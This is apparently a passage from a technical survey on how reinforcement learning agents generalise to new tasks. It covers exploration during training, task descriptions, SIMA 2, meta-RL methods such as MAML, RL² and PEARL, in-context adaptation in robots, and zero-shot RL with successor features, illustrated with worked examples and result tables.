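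The easy protocol has also remained in use. Both *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) train on the first 200 easy levels. The first paper tests on the full distribution and the second only on levels after the first 200, but this should make little difference because there are so many levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) keeps the 200 levels but replaces live play with a million recorded steps per game, which it uses to train a world model, a network that predicts how the game will respond to an action. Papers that use the same levels may still differ in the data they allow and the games they include, so their scores do not form a single ranking.

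### Exploring more of each training task

An agent can also learn more from the tasks it already has. Once it has almost mastered a training maze, it takes the shortest route nearly every time, so nearly all its new data come from a few corridors.

*Explore-Go* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of new task. A reachable task shares its states and rewards with a training task, such as a familiar maze with a different starting point. An unreachable task contains states that the agent could never have encountered in training, such as a maze with different walls. Practising in more parts of the training mazes directly improves performance on reachable tasks, but performance on unreachable tasks can still be arbitrarily bad.

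In experiments, wider exploration also helped with unreachable tasks. The proposed explanation is that the extra states act as data augmentation. An agent that has seen the same walls and goal from many positions is less likely to rely on incidental details of one route. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) describes a method that begins each training episode with a phase of pure exploration, so that the agent trains on more of the states in each task. The paper attributes the gains both to the additional states and to more accurate estimates of the return from them.

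ExpGen, by contrast, explores in the test level, which uses up part of the episode. Exploring only in training adds no steps at test time, but it lengthens training and may achieve little in tasks where a few careless steps end the episode.

### Describing the task

All the methods so far assume that the agent can tell from its observations what to do. If it can't, it needs a task description, and the form of that description determines whether it helps with a new task.

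The least useful form is a one-hot label, a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the task's number. Suppose the first layer of a policy network computes

$$h = \sigma(W_s s + W_c c + b),$$

where $s$ is the state, $c$ is the description, $W_s$, $W_c$ and $b$ are learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. If $c$ has its 1 in position $i$, the product $W_c c$ is simply column $i$ of $W_c$. Training on task $i$ adjusts that column and leaves the columns of all other tasks alone, because their entries in $c$ are zero. When the agent is given the label of a new task, the network uses a column that no reward has ever influenced. Its values are still the random ones from before training.

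A structured description is built from parts that recur across tasks. For example, instructions might have three slots, for which object to pick up, where to put it and what to do next. With four options per slot, there are $4^3 = 64$ tasks. One-hot labels for whole tasks need 64 columns of input weights, and training on 16 tasks leaves 48 of them untrained. If each slot has its own one-hot label, 12 columns are enough, and 16 well-chosen tasks train all of them. A new combination then uses only trained columns, but the agent may still fail on it because later layers of the network can memorise the particular combinations seen in training.

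*Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) tested robot policies on 64 instructions of this kind. The policies learned from demonstrations instead of rewards, but they also had to understand new instructions. After training on 16 tasks chosen to contain every pair of options exactly once, they succeeded 78.2% of the time on unseen combinations, compared with 78.6% overall for policies trained on all 64 tasks. When demonstrations were limited, concentrating them on the 16 tasks worked better than spreading them over all 64. Every option appeared in training, so the result does not show how the policies would handle an entirely new object.

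Nearby parameter vectors usually describe similar tasks, so an agent trained with friction at 0.3 and 0.5 has a reasonable chance of doing well at 0.4, though less at 2.0. A Procgen seed is also a number, but level 201 is no more like level 200 than any other level is, so giving the agent the seed would help it no more than a one-hot label would.

### An instruction-following agent in unseen games

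Natural language is the most flexible kind of description if the agent already understands the words. Google DeepMind's first SIMA agent learned language from scratch, using people's annotations of recorded gameplay, and could not follow instructions outside that vocabulary. Its successor, SIMA 2 (SIMA Team, 2025), starts from Gemini Flash-Lite, one of the smaller language models in Google's Gemini family. Its gameplay training was entirely in English, yet it can follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it reasons that it should look for a red one.

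SIMA 2 receives video frames and an instruction, and it writes text that a program converts into key presses and mouse movements. It has no access to the game's internal state. The team trained it in three research environments and seven commercial games, mostly on data from people playing them, and mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data so that the model would keep its general abilities. Gemini also added written reasoning and dialogue to a smaller set of recordings. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could check.

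The team measured success rates in two of the games it had kept out of this training: *ASKA*, a Viking survival game that became available in 2024, and Minecraft. In Minecraft, the agent attempted 50 types of task from the MineDojo benchmark, each from 15 starting configurations. SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than the first SIMA agent's in both games. In Minecraft, it completed tasks of 26 types, compared with two for its predecessor. A type counted as completed even if the agent failed from some starting configurations, so this is not a success rate of 52%.

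For comparison, the SIMA Team recruited people who had played video games but neither of these two. On their first attempts, they succeeded on about 32% of 25 *ASKA* tasks and 19% of 16 Minecraft tasks. The team counted only first attempts because people learned a game's mechanics within two or three tasks and were then no longer beginners. The team thinks the agent's initial ability is approaching that of these players, but warns against reading too much into the comparison. People ran out of time more often than the agent did, while the agent more often explored badly.

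The underlying language model, Gemini, may already have encountered both games. It knew a good deal about Minecraft because the game is widely discussed online, and the team chose Minecraft partly to see whether the agent could use that knowledge. But knowledge alone was not enough to play. Without gameplay training, Flash-Lite succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks in the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%.

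The team also had SIMA 2 practise navigation in city scenes generated by Genie 3, a model that creates explorable 3D environments, while Gemini scored its attempts. SIMA 2's scores then improved on most of the test tasks in natural landscapes, where it had not practised. In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a version of the generator with more advanced physics.

### Learning from a single training context

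Generating many tasks is not always possible, since a laboratory may have only one robot, for example. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, by James Chapman, Kedar Karhadkar and Guido Montúfar, replaces the missing tasks with knowledge of how the environment changes with its parameters. The agent trains in one context $c_0$. For each step it takes, the developers must also know how the next state and the reward would have changed if the context had been slightly different. Equations of motion often provide these derivatives.

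The method, context sample enhancement, uses them to turn a real step into an imaginary one from a nearby context. Let $T$ be the function that gives the next state $s'$, and let $\Delta c$ be the change in context. The corrected next state and reward are

$$\bar{s}' = s' + \partial_c T\,\Delta c, \qquad \bar{r} = r + \partial_c R\,\Delta c + \partial_{s'} R\;\partial_c T\,\Delta c .$$

The reward has two corrections because the context can affect it directly and through the next state. During training, the algorithm draws a random $\Delta c$ for each recorded step, applies the corrections and learns from the result as if it were real data. The policy receives $c$ as an input, so it learns to act differently in different contexts.

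A one-dimensional version of an environment from the paper shows how accurate this is. The next state is $s' = s + a + c$ and the reward is $s'c$. With $c_0 = 0.5$, $s = 0$ and $a = 0.2$, the agent reaches $s' = 0.7$ and earns 0.35. For $\Delta c = 0.1$, the formulas give a next state of 0.8, which is exact, and a reward of $0.35 + 0.07 + 0.05 = 0.47$. The true reward is 0.48. For $\Delta c = 0.2$, the estimated reward is 0.59 and the true reward is 0.63. Doubling $\Delta c$ quadruples the error, from 0.01 to 0.04.

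Chapman and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds for whole episodes. The error in the estimated return of a fixed policy grows at most with the square of the distance from $c_0$ if the dynamics, rewards and policy are smooth enough and the discount factor is small enough. If the estimates are within $\delta$ of the true returns for all suitably smooth policies, any such policy that is within $\epsilon$ of optimal in the imaginary contexts is within $2\delta + 2\epsilon$ of optimal in the real ones.

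In their experiments, the method did almost as well as local domain randomisation, which has the advantage of collecting real data from the nearby contexts. In one task, a simulated cheetah has to run at a speed given by the context. For target speeds between 0 and 2, both methods did almost as well as in the training context, while ordinary training did worse. Above 2.6, ordinary training did best. On a pendulum task with a large target torque, the method beat local domain randomisation by a wide margin.

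The requirements rule out many problems. The agent has to see the context, and the practical algorithm assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. The environment also has to change smoothly with the context. There is no derivative with respect to a Procgen seed, and a small change in a wall's position can block a route.

### Choosing which tasks to train on

If developers can train on several tasks, they have to choose which ones. Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Estimating Task-Space Complexity for Zero-shot Generalization*, consider a library of controllers, each trained on one "source" task and then used unchanged on similar tasks. This avoids the compromise of using a single policy for every task, but picking the right controller requires knowing the new task's context.

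Training is partly random, so the same source task $\theta$ can produce different controllers. Let $\Pi(\theta)$ be the set of them and $J(\theta,\pi)$ the performance of controller $\pi$ on task $\theta$. The "signed divergence" is the largest loss that any of these controllers suffers when it moves to another task $\tilde\theta$:

$$D(\theta;\tilde\theta) = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi(\theta)} \big(J(\theta,\pi) - J(\tilde\theta,\pi)\big).$$

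A source covers every task for which this loss is at most a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$.

The loss depends on the direction of transfer. In an example from the paper, training may produce either of two controllers. Controller A earns 10 on task 1 and 5 on task 2, while controller B earns 0 on task 1 and 8 on task 2. From task 1 to task 2, the largest loss is 5, because A drops from 10 to 5 and B improves. In the other direction it is 8, because B drops from 8 to 0. With a tolerance of 6, training on task 1 covers both tasks, but training on task 2 does not. A distance between the tasks' parameters would not capture this difference, since it is the same in both directions. Coverage does not guarantee good performance, however, because controller B counts as transferring well from task 1 even though it earns nothing there.

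Finding the smallest set of sources that covers all tasks is computationally hard. Cho and colleagues use a greedy rule that repeatedly picks the source covering the most remaining tasks. They tested it on a weight attached to a spring and damper, with a grid of 10,000 combinations of stiffness and damping, and on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, with a grid of 400 combinations of pole length and cart mass. The table gives the number of sources needed to cover each grid. The first three rows use a cautious estimate of each source's coverage, and the last uses measurements at every grid point.

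| How to choose the sources | Spring and damper | CartPole |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 139 | 229 |
| At random among uncovered tasks | 296 (median) | 290 (mean) |
| Evenly spaced | 1,156 | 400 (all of them) |
| Greedy rule with full measurement | 4 | 31 |

The greedy rule needs 53% fewer controllers than random choice for the spring and 21% fewer for CartPole. The last row shows a much larger effect. Most of the 139 sources are needed only because the estimate treats the covered region as a small ball, when the true region can extend far in some directions. On the large grid, estimating takes about a sixth as many evaluations as full measurement. On the CartPole grid, full measurement needs both fewer evaluations and fewer sources.

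These savings apply to the number of controllers in the finished library, not to the amount of training, because the procedure first trains controllers for every candidate task. For CartPole, this means five training runs of a million steps for each of the 400 combinations. An earlier method by some of the same researchers, model-based transfer learning, does aim to reduce training. It assumes that the loss grows in proportion to the distance between contexts, and Cho and colleagues cite gains in sample efficiency of up to 43 times over training on every task separately or on all of them together.

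## Training an agent to adapt within a few episodes

An agent needs a way to turn experience from early episodes into better behaviour in later ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning is one way, but it can take hundreds of thousands of steps to learn a single task from scratch. Meta-RL uses the training tasks to produce a procedure that learns new tasks faster.

### The inner and outer loops

Beck and colleagues describe meta-RL as two nested learning processes. The inner loop is the learning procedure $f_\theta$, which adapts to one task by turning the data $\mathcal{D}$ collected so far into policy parameters, $\phi = f_\theta(\mathcal{D})$. The outer loop runs the inner loop on many training tasks and adjusts $\theta$ to raise the returns. At test time, only the inner loop runs.

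Their running example is a robot chef. The outer loop trains it in many kitchens, so the inner loop only has to learn what is different in a customer's home, such as where the pots are. The outer loop needs more data than ordinary training, but developers run it only once.

Most few-shot methods use one of three kinds of inner loop:

| Method | What changes in a new task | How soon it can change | On tasks unlike those in training |
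|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | the policy's weights | after a batch of complete episodes | can keep learning, though slowly |
| RL² | the network's hidden state | at every step | often fails to adapt |
| Task inference | the estimate of which task this is | at every step or every episode | fails if the estimate cannot represent the task |

### MAML: learning where to start

MAML keeps an ordinary learning algorithm as its inner loop and learns only the weights from which that algorithm starts. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced it for image classification and regression as well as reinforcement learning. In a new task $i$, the agent first collects data $\mathcal{D}_0^i$ with the starting weights $\phi_0$ and takes a gradient step:

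$$\phi_1^i = \phi_0 + \alpha\,\nabla_{\phi_0}\hat{J}\big(\mathcal{D}_0^i, \pi_{\phi_0}\big).$$

Here $\hat{J}$ is an estimate of the return, and $\alpha$ is the size of the step. During training, the agent then collects more data $\mathcal{D}_1^i$ with the updated policy, and the outer loop adjusts the starting weights:

$$\phi_0 \leftarrow \phi_0 + \beta\,\nabla_{\phi_0}\sum_i \hat{J}\big(\mathcal{D}_1^i, \pi_{\phi_1^i}\big).$$

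The second equation raises the return after the inner update. Because $\phi_1^i$ depends on a gradient, the calculation involves second derivatives. Finn and colleagues found that ignoring them made almost no difference in an image classification test and sped up the network computation by about a third.

A small example shows how MAML differs from ordinary pretraining. Suppose a policy has one parameter, $\phi$. Its return is $-\phi^2$ in task A and $-0.1(\phi-1)^2$ in task B, so the best value is 0 in A and 1 in B. Pretraining maximises the average return, which gives $\phi \approx 0.09$. This is close to A's optimum because return falls faster away from the optimum in A than in B. With a step size of 0.5, MAML gives $\phi = 1$. From there, one gradient step in A reaches 0, and in B the policy is already optimal.

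| Starting point | Average return before the update | Average return after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, $\phi_0 \approx 0.09$ | −0.045 | −0.033 |
| MAML, $\phi_0 = 1$ | −0.5 | 0 |

MAML's outer loop optimises only performance after the update, so the initial policy performs far worse before it. Training for few-shot adaptation can therefore reduce zero-shot performance.

Finn and colleagues tested MAML on a simulated cheetah and a four-legged "ant" that had to run at a given speed or in a given direction. The MAML policy performed well after two or three gradient steps. A policy pretrained on the same tasks and then fine-tuned adapted much more slowly, and in some cases did worse than one that started from random weights. Part of the reason is probably that a single pretrained policy has to compromise between running forwards and running backwards, which require opposite movements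 from the same starting position.

The term "few-shot" fits these experiments only loosely. Each gradient update used 20 episodes of 200 timesteps (4,000 timesteps), or 40 episodes (8,000 timesteps) for the ant's direction task. Fewer episodes would give a noisier estimate of the gradient. Beck and colleagues point out that a robot chef that adapts this way might touch a hot stove several times before an update taught it not to.

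MAML's inner loop can keep learning in a task unlike any in training. For example, a cooking agent trained with MAML could eventually learn to use a stove even if none of its training kitchens had one. The inner loop has the same guarantees as an ordinary policy-gradient method, but these are weak, and a single step based on noisy data can make the policy worse.

### RL²: learning in a network's memory

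RL² does not specify a learning rule for the inner loop. The policy is a recurrent network with weights $\theta$, and adaptation consists of changes to its hidden state $h_t$, which takes the place of $\phi$:

$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1};\; r_{t-1},\, a_{t-1},\, s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t, s_t).$$

The network receives its previous action and reward along with the current state. Duan and colleagues also give it a signal that marks the end of an episode. The hidden state carries over from one episode to the next and resets only when the task changes. The outer loop is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises the return over the whole lifetime. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the weight updates "slow learning" and the changes in the hidden state a form of fast adaptation. The weights stay fixed in a new task, so RL² is a form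 of in-context adaptation, which works through memory or context alone.

Duan and colleagues compared the learned procedure with algorithms designed by people. In one test, an agent chose repeatedly among 50 options that each paid 1 with an unknown probability. Over 10 choices, RL² earned 6.8 on average, compared with 6.5 for an approximation of the Gittins index, a method optimal for an endless series of choices with discounted rewards. Over 500 choices, RL² earned 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7, while choosing at random earned 249.6. When the researchers trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index, it matched that method, so the network could represent a better strategy than the one the outer loop had found.

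They also trained agents in small mazes, with two episodes in each maze. In new mazes of the same size, successful attempts took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. The agent already reached the target in 99.3% of first episodes, so nearly all the improvement was in speed. In mazes larger than any in training, the average fell from 180.1 to 151.8 steps. The second attempt was at least as short as the first in 91.7% of the small mazes but only 71.4% of the large ones. Occasionally the agent forgot where the target was and searched for it again. Running it for five episodes brought no further gain, and the fifth attempt in the small mazes took 43.9 steps. These figures come from the best training run, and results varied greatly with the network's initial weights.

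Because its hidden state changes at every step, a cooking agent trained with RL² could learn to avoid a hot surface after touching it once. But the agent's learning procedure comes entirely from its training tasks, so that procedure may not work on other tasks. Beck and colleagues think an agent that has never seen a stove is unlikely to learn to use one. Such networks are also hard to train, and DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team relied on a curriculum of tasks and on distillation to train a large transformer.

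### Task inference: keeping a belief about the task

Task-inference methods separate working out which task the agent is in from deciding how to act in it. The agent's belief at step $t$ is a probability distribution over tasks, given everything it has observed:

$$b_t(M) = p(M \mid s_0, a_0, r_0, \ldots, s_t).$$

In the eight-box room, the belief starts at 1/8 for each box. If the first box the agent opens is empty, that box's probability falls to 0 and each of the others rises to 1/7. Once the agent finds the reward, the probability for that box is 1. The belief contains everything in the agent's history that matters for its next choice. The order in which it opened the empty boxes, for example, doesn't matter.

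Computing the belief exactly is possible only for the simplest families of tasks, so neural networks are used to approximate it. Some methods rely on descriptions of the training tasks, such as the coordinates of the stove in each simulated kitchen. A network learns to predict the description from the agent's experience, and at test time the policy uses this prediction.

VariBAD, as Beck and colleagues explain, represents the task by a latent variable and needs no task description. The latent variable is a short list of numbers whose meaning the network learns by using them to predict the states and rewards in the agent's lifetime. At every step, the network outputs a mean and a variance for these numbers. The policy receives both, so it can behave differently while the task is still uncertain.

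PEARL also learns a distribution over a latent variable, but uses it for posterior sampling. At the start of each episode it draws one sample from the distribution, and the agent acts for the whole episode as if that sample were correct. The new data then narrow the distribution for the next episode.

Predicting the task gives the network an extra training signal, which can make training more stable and efficient than using returns alone. This approach has much the same weakness as a task description. If the new task has a feature that the latent variable cannot express, a better estimate of that variable will not help, but a gradient step still might.

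### Exploration and Bayes-optimal policies

A reinforcement learning agent has to collect its own data, whereas a learner in few-shot image classification receives a fixed set of labelled examples. What the agent can learn therefore depends on what it tries. If an agent in the eight-box room opens the same empty box in every episode, no inner loop can infer the reward's location from the resulting data.

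Exploration can lower the return of the episode in which it takes place. A Bayes-optimal policy makes the best possible trade-off, given the agent's uncertainty about the task. To define it, Beck and colleagues use the Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which the belief becomes part of the state, $s_t^+ = (s_t, b_t)$, and the reward is the average over the tasks the agent still considers possible:

$$R^+(s_t, b_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim b_t}\big[R(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

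The policy can now plan for how an action changes both the state of the environment and what the agent knows. Information is valuable only if it raises later rewards, so a Bayes-optimal chef would look for the knives and ignore the pictures on the wall. Maximising the total of $R^+$ is the same as maximising the meta-RL objective with $K = 0$. In principle, RL² can learn a Bayes-optimal policy, because the history it receives is enough to compute the belief. MAML can adapt only after complete episodes.

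Suppose the eight-box room also contains a sealed envelope with a note that identifies the right box. In each episode the agent can either open one box or read the note, and reading the note earns nothing. With a lifetime of one episode, the Bayes-optimal policy opens a box and earns 1/8 on average. With a lifetime of eight episodes, it reads the note first and earns 1 in each of the other seven. Trying a new box each time until it finds the reward would earn 4.5 on average. For any lifetime of two or more episodes, the policy with the highest total return reads the note first, so it differs from the policy with the best zero-shot score because it always earns 0 in the first episode.

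An agent using posterior sampling would never read the note. It samples one possible location for the reward and acts as if that location were certain, so it has no use for the note. It would earn 4.5 over eight episodes instead of 7.

Exploration episodes whose rewards do not count can make much larger risks worthwhile. Suppose that reading the note also incurs a penalty of 10, perhaps because opening the envelope damages the robot, and that the lifetime is two episodes. If both episodes count, reading the note and then opening the right box earns −9, while trying two boxes earns 0.375 on average, so the agent should leave the envelope alone. If only the second episode counts, the damage still happens but is left out of the objective. Reading the note then gives a score of 1 and trying boxes only 0.25, so the agent should read it.

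Beck and colleagues describe a milder version of this contrast. If the first episodes don't count towards the agent's return, the best plan for the robot chef may be to search every drawer before it starts to cook. If every episode counts, it may do better to look for utensils while the water boils, even if it ends up with worse ones.

Learning to explore is difficult because exploring and using what is found depend on each other. If the chef is rewarded only for a finished meal, looking for ingredients brings no reward until it can cook, and it cannot learn to cook until it finds them. DREAM, another task-inference method, avoids this by training a separate exploration policy. It rewards that policy at each step for improving the estimate of the task, counting only information that the main policy needs. But it requires descriptions of the training tasks and enough free episodes to find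 this information.

In MAML, the starting policy's actions determine the data used for the update, and so affect the return after it. Implementations often leave this effect out of the outer gradient because estimates of it are very noisy. When they do, the starting policy gets no credit for collecting useful data.

### The challenge from plain fine-tuning

A simpler approach is to train one policy on all the training tasks, without an inner loop, and then fine-tune it by continuing ordinary reinforcement learning on the new task. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, found that this worked at least as well as meta-RL when new tasks differed greatly from the training tasks. They argued that most earlier studies had tested only small variations, such as a change in friction or running direction.

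They compared fine-tuning with RL², PEARL and Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML. Not every method suited every benchmark, so they tested RL² only on CoinRun and PEARL only on the other two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Training tasks | New tasks | Experience in each new task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, a Procgen game | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels | 20 levels | 2 million steps | fine-tuning best; RL² did not improve |
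| RLBench, with a simulated robot arm | 10 | 1 at a time, in five tests | practice, with 0, 1 or 2 demonstrations | fine-tuning level with Reptile and well ahead of PEARL without demonstrations |
| Atari games | up to 10 | 5 | 100,000 steps | results varied by game; training from scratch was competitive |

In CoinRun, weak training performance cannot fully explain why RL² failed to adapt. With 10,000 training levels, RL² scored 7.8 on those levels, slightly more than the 7.5 scored by the policy that was later fine-tuned. With only 100 levels, RL² did learn poorly, scoring 4.7 compared with the other policy's 9.7.

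On new RLBench tasks, the pretrained policy succeeded before any fine-tuning in 63% of attempts at pushing a button and 36% at picking up a cup, but it never took the lid off a saucepan. PEARL started at about the same level as the other pretrained agents and then failed to improve. Mandi and colleagues suggest that the training tasks looked so different from one another that PEARL could recognise them from the images alone, and so never learned to use its experience. Two further tests support this. When the tasks differed only in the colour of the button, PEARL did adapt. When the researchers fine-tuned a PEARL agent on three new Atari games, it improved about as much as the other pretrained agents. The pretrained weights were therefore a usable starting point, and PEARL's weakness was in adapting without changing them.

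These results are strong evidence for fine-tuning as a baseline, but they do not show that it works within a few episodes, since two million steps in one CoinRun level is a great deal of practice. Mandi and colleagues also assume that a single observation can distinguish any two tasks. This excludes problems like the eight-box room, where the agent has to discover a hidden fact, and the cheetah's choice of direction, where MAML had beaten fine-tuning. They acknowledge that ten training tasks may be too few to learn representations that transfer well.

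Mandi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that fine-tuning also beat both RL² and MAML on Meta-World, a set of robot manipulation tasks. Beck and colleagues, writing a year later, note that when training tasks or data for adaptation are scarce, leaving out the inner loop during training and fine-tuning afterwards can work better. They also describe hybrids in which an agent first adapts quickly using its memory, then keeps improving through gradient updates.

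### In-context adaptation in robots

Robotics researchers can now add memory to broadly trained policies. Vision-language-action models, such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5, take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. On its own, π0.5 cannot improve through experience after deployment. In *VLRLA*, Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave it a way to do so without changing its weights.

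The original model has an encoder, which processes the images and the instruction, and an "action expert", which turns the encoder's output $z_t$ into movements. In the main version of VLRLA, both stay frozen. A new module between them keeps a memory $M_t$ of earlier observations, actions, rewards and episode endings, and uses it to correct the encoder's output:

$$(M_t, \Delta z_t) = f_\theta(\,\cdot \mid M_{t-1}), \qquad z'_t = z_t + \Delta z_t.$$

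The dot stands for the latest inputs. The correction is zero at the start of training, so the robot behaves exactly as it did before. Only the memory changes in a new task, as in RL².

The outer loop is different from that of RL², because the module learns from recordings. Shi and colleagues first fine-tuned π0.5 with PPO in simulation and recorded its attempts, including the failures, over 25 rounds of training. They then trained the module to reproduce the recorded actions in order, an approach known as algorithm distillation. In its basic form, the loss is

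$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, \ell, \mathcal{C}_t)\Big],$$

where $o_t$ is the observation, $\ell$ the instruction and $\mathcal{C}_t$ the history so far. Because later attempts in the recordings tend to be better, the module can predict them well only if it learns how behaviour improves with experience.

Shi and colleagues tested VLRLA on six tasks from these recordings and six unseen ones in RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. They compared it with the original π0.5; GRPO, which fine-tunes the model's weights by reinforcement learning; and RoboTTT, which also adapts from its history but receives no rewards. The table gives average success rates over 128 variations of each task.

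| Method | Six seen tasks | Six unseen tasks | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 48.6% | 53.3% | 50.9% |
| GRPO | 59.2% | 60.8% | 60.0% |
| RoboTTT | 57.8% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| VLRLA | 66.2% | 60.6% | 63.4% |

VLRLA improved on π0.5 in all 12 tasks, by an average of 17.6 percentage points on the seen tasks and 7.3 on the unseen ones. On unseen tasks it was almost level with GRPO and led RoboTTT by only 2 points, a gap that could be due to chance. Shi and colleagues also had to write their own version of RoboTTT because the official code was not available.

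The paper does not explain why the gain was smaller on unseen tasks, but its results suggest some reasons. Two of the unseen tasks left little room for improvement, since π0.5 already succeeded more than 90% of the time. One seen task, handing over a microphone, also raised the average gain for seen tasks considerably, because its success rate rose by 40.6 points. Without these three tasks, the gains are 13.0 points for seen tasks and 8.6 for unseen ones. The remaining difference may arise because the training recordings contain successful actions for the seen tasks, which the module can learn directly. In an unseen task, it has to rely on what it learned about improving in general. Seen and unseen tasks can still be closely related. For example, placing an object to the left of another is a seen task, while placing it to the right is an unseen one.

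These averages do not separate the first episode from later ones, so some of the gain may come from better initial behaviour. Other experiments tracked the agent over time, using a simpler version of VLRLA that replaced the action expert with a new action module. In two tasks, success rose as the memory filled. When the agent kept reusing the memory of its first episode, it improved once and then stopped improving. With the memory blanked, success stayed near zero. The intact agent started at about 55% in one of these tasks, so losing earlier episodes should not by itself cause such a large drop. Blanking the memory may also have disrupted behaviour within an episode.

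In real-robot tests, an arm had to put an apple, a starfruit or a grape into a bowl or onto a plate. It had seen all of these objects in training. The original π0.5 succeeded in 21 of 45 attempts. VLRLA, which is built on π0.5, succeeded in 19 of 45 in its first episode, 22 in its second, 27 in its third and 28 in its fourth. Nearly all of this improvement came from the apple and the starfruit, while results for the grape went up and down. VLRLA also outperformed π0.5 over 25 runs with a pepper and a metal pot, neither of which had appeared in training.

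The training data for the fruit task came from people correcting the robot by remote control, not from a reinforcement learning algorithm. The recordings formed four sets, with people correcting none, a third, two thirds or all of each attempt, and the success rate rose from 35% in the first set to 93% in the last. Shi and colleagues joined one attempt from each set into a sequence. The module learned from these sequences how to improve, even though no single learner had produced them.

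In a final test by Shi and colleagues, a robot had to put a power adapter "into the plate", but there were two plates, one green and one yellow, and only one earned a reward. If both are equally likely to be the right one, no policy can succeed more than half the time in the first episode, but after that the robot can tell which plate is right from a single reward or its absence. To teach the robot to use this information, Shi and colleagues paired training sequences that began with the same attempt. In one sequence, the attempt earned a reward and the robot kept using the same plate, while in the other it earned nothing and the robot switched. In 44 test runs, the success rate rose as soon as the robot had received a reward signal from its first episode.

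## Inferring a new objective from reward-labelled data

Meta-RL requires developers to write many reward functions in advance. Zero-shot RL avoids this by training a behaviour foundation model, which learns policies for a range of possible objectives in one environment. When someone specifies a new reward function, a short calculation selects a matching policy.

### Features and successor features

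A feature map $\phi$ describes each state by a list of $d$ numbers. For a walking robot, two of them might be its speed and the height of its torso, although learned features rarely have such clear meanings. A task vector $z$ gives each feature a weight and so defines a reward function:

$$r_z(s) = \phi(s)\cdot z .$$

With only speed and height as features, $z = (1, 0)$ rewards the robot for moving fast and $z = (0, -1)$ for staying low.

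The successor features $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the discounted total of the features that the agent can expect to collect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t \phi(s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0=s,\, a_0=a,\, \pi\Big].$$

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expected return is the same weighted sum of their totals:

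$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot z .$$

Anyone who knows $\psi^\pi$ can therefore work out how well $\pi$ would do under a new reward by changing $z$, without running $\pi$ again. To find a good policy for the new reward, most behaviour foundation models learn a family of policies $\pi_z$, one for each task vector, using a single network that takes $z$ as an input.

Pre-training uses recorded transitions $(s, a, s')$ without rewards. The algorithm repeatedly draws a random $z$, adjusts $\psi$ so that

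$$\psi(s,a,z) \approx \phi(s') + \gamma\,\psi\big(s', \pi_z(s'), z\big),$$

and shifts $\pi_z$ towards the actions with the highest $\psi(s,a,z)\cdot z$. The rewards it optimises are invented ones that say nothing about later tasks, so Di Ventura and colleagues call this training "pseudo reward-free".

At test time, the agent receives states $s_i$ with rewards $r_i$ and finds the task vector that fits them best by least squares:

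$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \big(r_i - \phi(s_i)\cdot z\big)^2 .$$

The agent then follows $\pi_{z^*}$ without updating any weights. This policy is optimal if the reward is exactly linear in the features and pre-training was perfect.

### A worked example

Suppose an environment has three states with two features each. The table gives two reward functions and the least-squares fit to each.

| State | Features | Reward 1 | Fit to reward 1 | Reward 2 | Fit to reward 2 |
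|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10/3 |
| B | (0, 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1/3 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 5 | 11/3 |

$z = (2, -1)$ fits reward 1 exactly in every state. The agent can go left, with successor features $(3, 1)$, or right, with $(4, 4)$. Going left is worth $3 \cdot 2 - 1 = 5$ and going right is worth $4 \cdot 2 - 4 = 4$, so the agent goes left.

Reward 2 differs only in state C, but no task vector can fit all three states. The best fit is $z = (10/3, 1/3)$, which is off by 4/3 in every state. If the successor features stay the same, going left appears to be worth about 10.3 and going right about 14.7, so the preferred action changes from left to right.

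Whether the flip is correct depends on which states the agent visits, which the successor features do not record. The total $(4, 4)$ for going right could come from four visits to C, worth 20 under reward 2, or from four visits each to A and B, worth only 4. (Any remaining time passes in a state with features of zero and no reward.) If going left means three visits to A and one to B, it is worth 5. Going right is much better in the first case and slightly worse in the second, but the estimates are identical. Under reward 1, the ambiguity does no harm because going right is worth 4 either way.

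The fit also depends on how often each state appears in the data. With 20 samples each of A and B for every sample of C, the task vector becomes about $(2.18, -0.82)$ and C's estimated reward drops to 1.36. The agent then goes left again, even if going right leads straight to C.

### Forward–backward representations

The designer must choose how to learn $\phi$, and a poor choice can leave out information that a later task needs. Forward–backward representations (FB), the main variant of the method, instead start from the successor measure, which is the expected discounted number of visits to each state. Multiplying each state's visits by its reward and summing gives the expected return for any reward function, even one that is not linear in some set of features.

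The full successor measure is too large to store in most environments. Even a small grid with 104 states and four actions needs 43,264 numbers for one policy. FB approximates each number by multiplying two short vectors:

$$m^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^+) \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot B(s^+).$$
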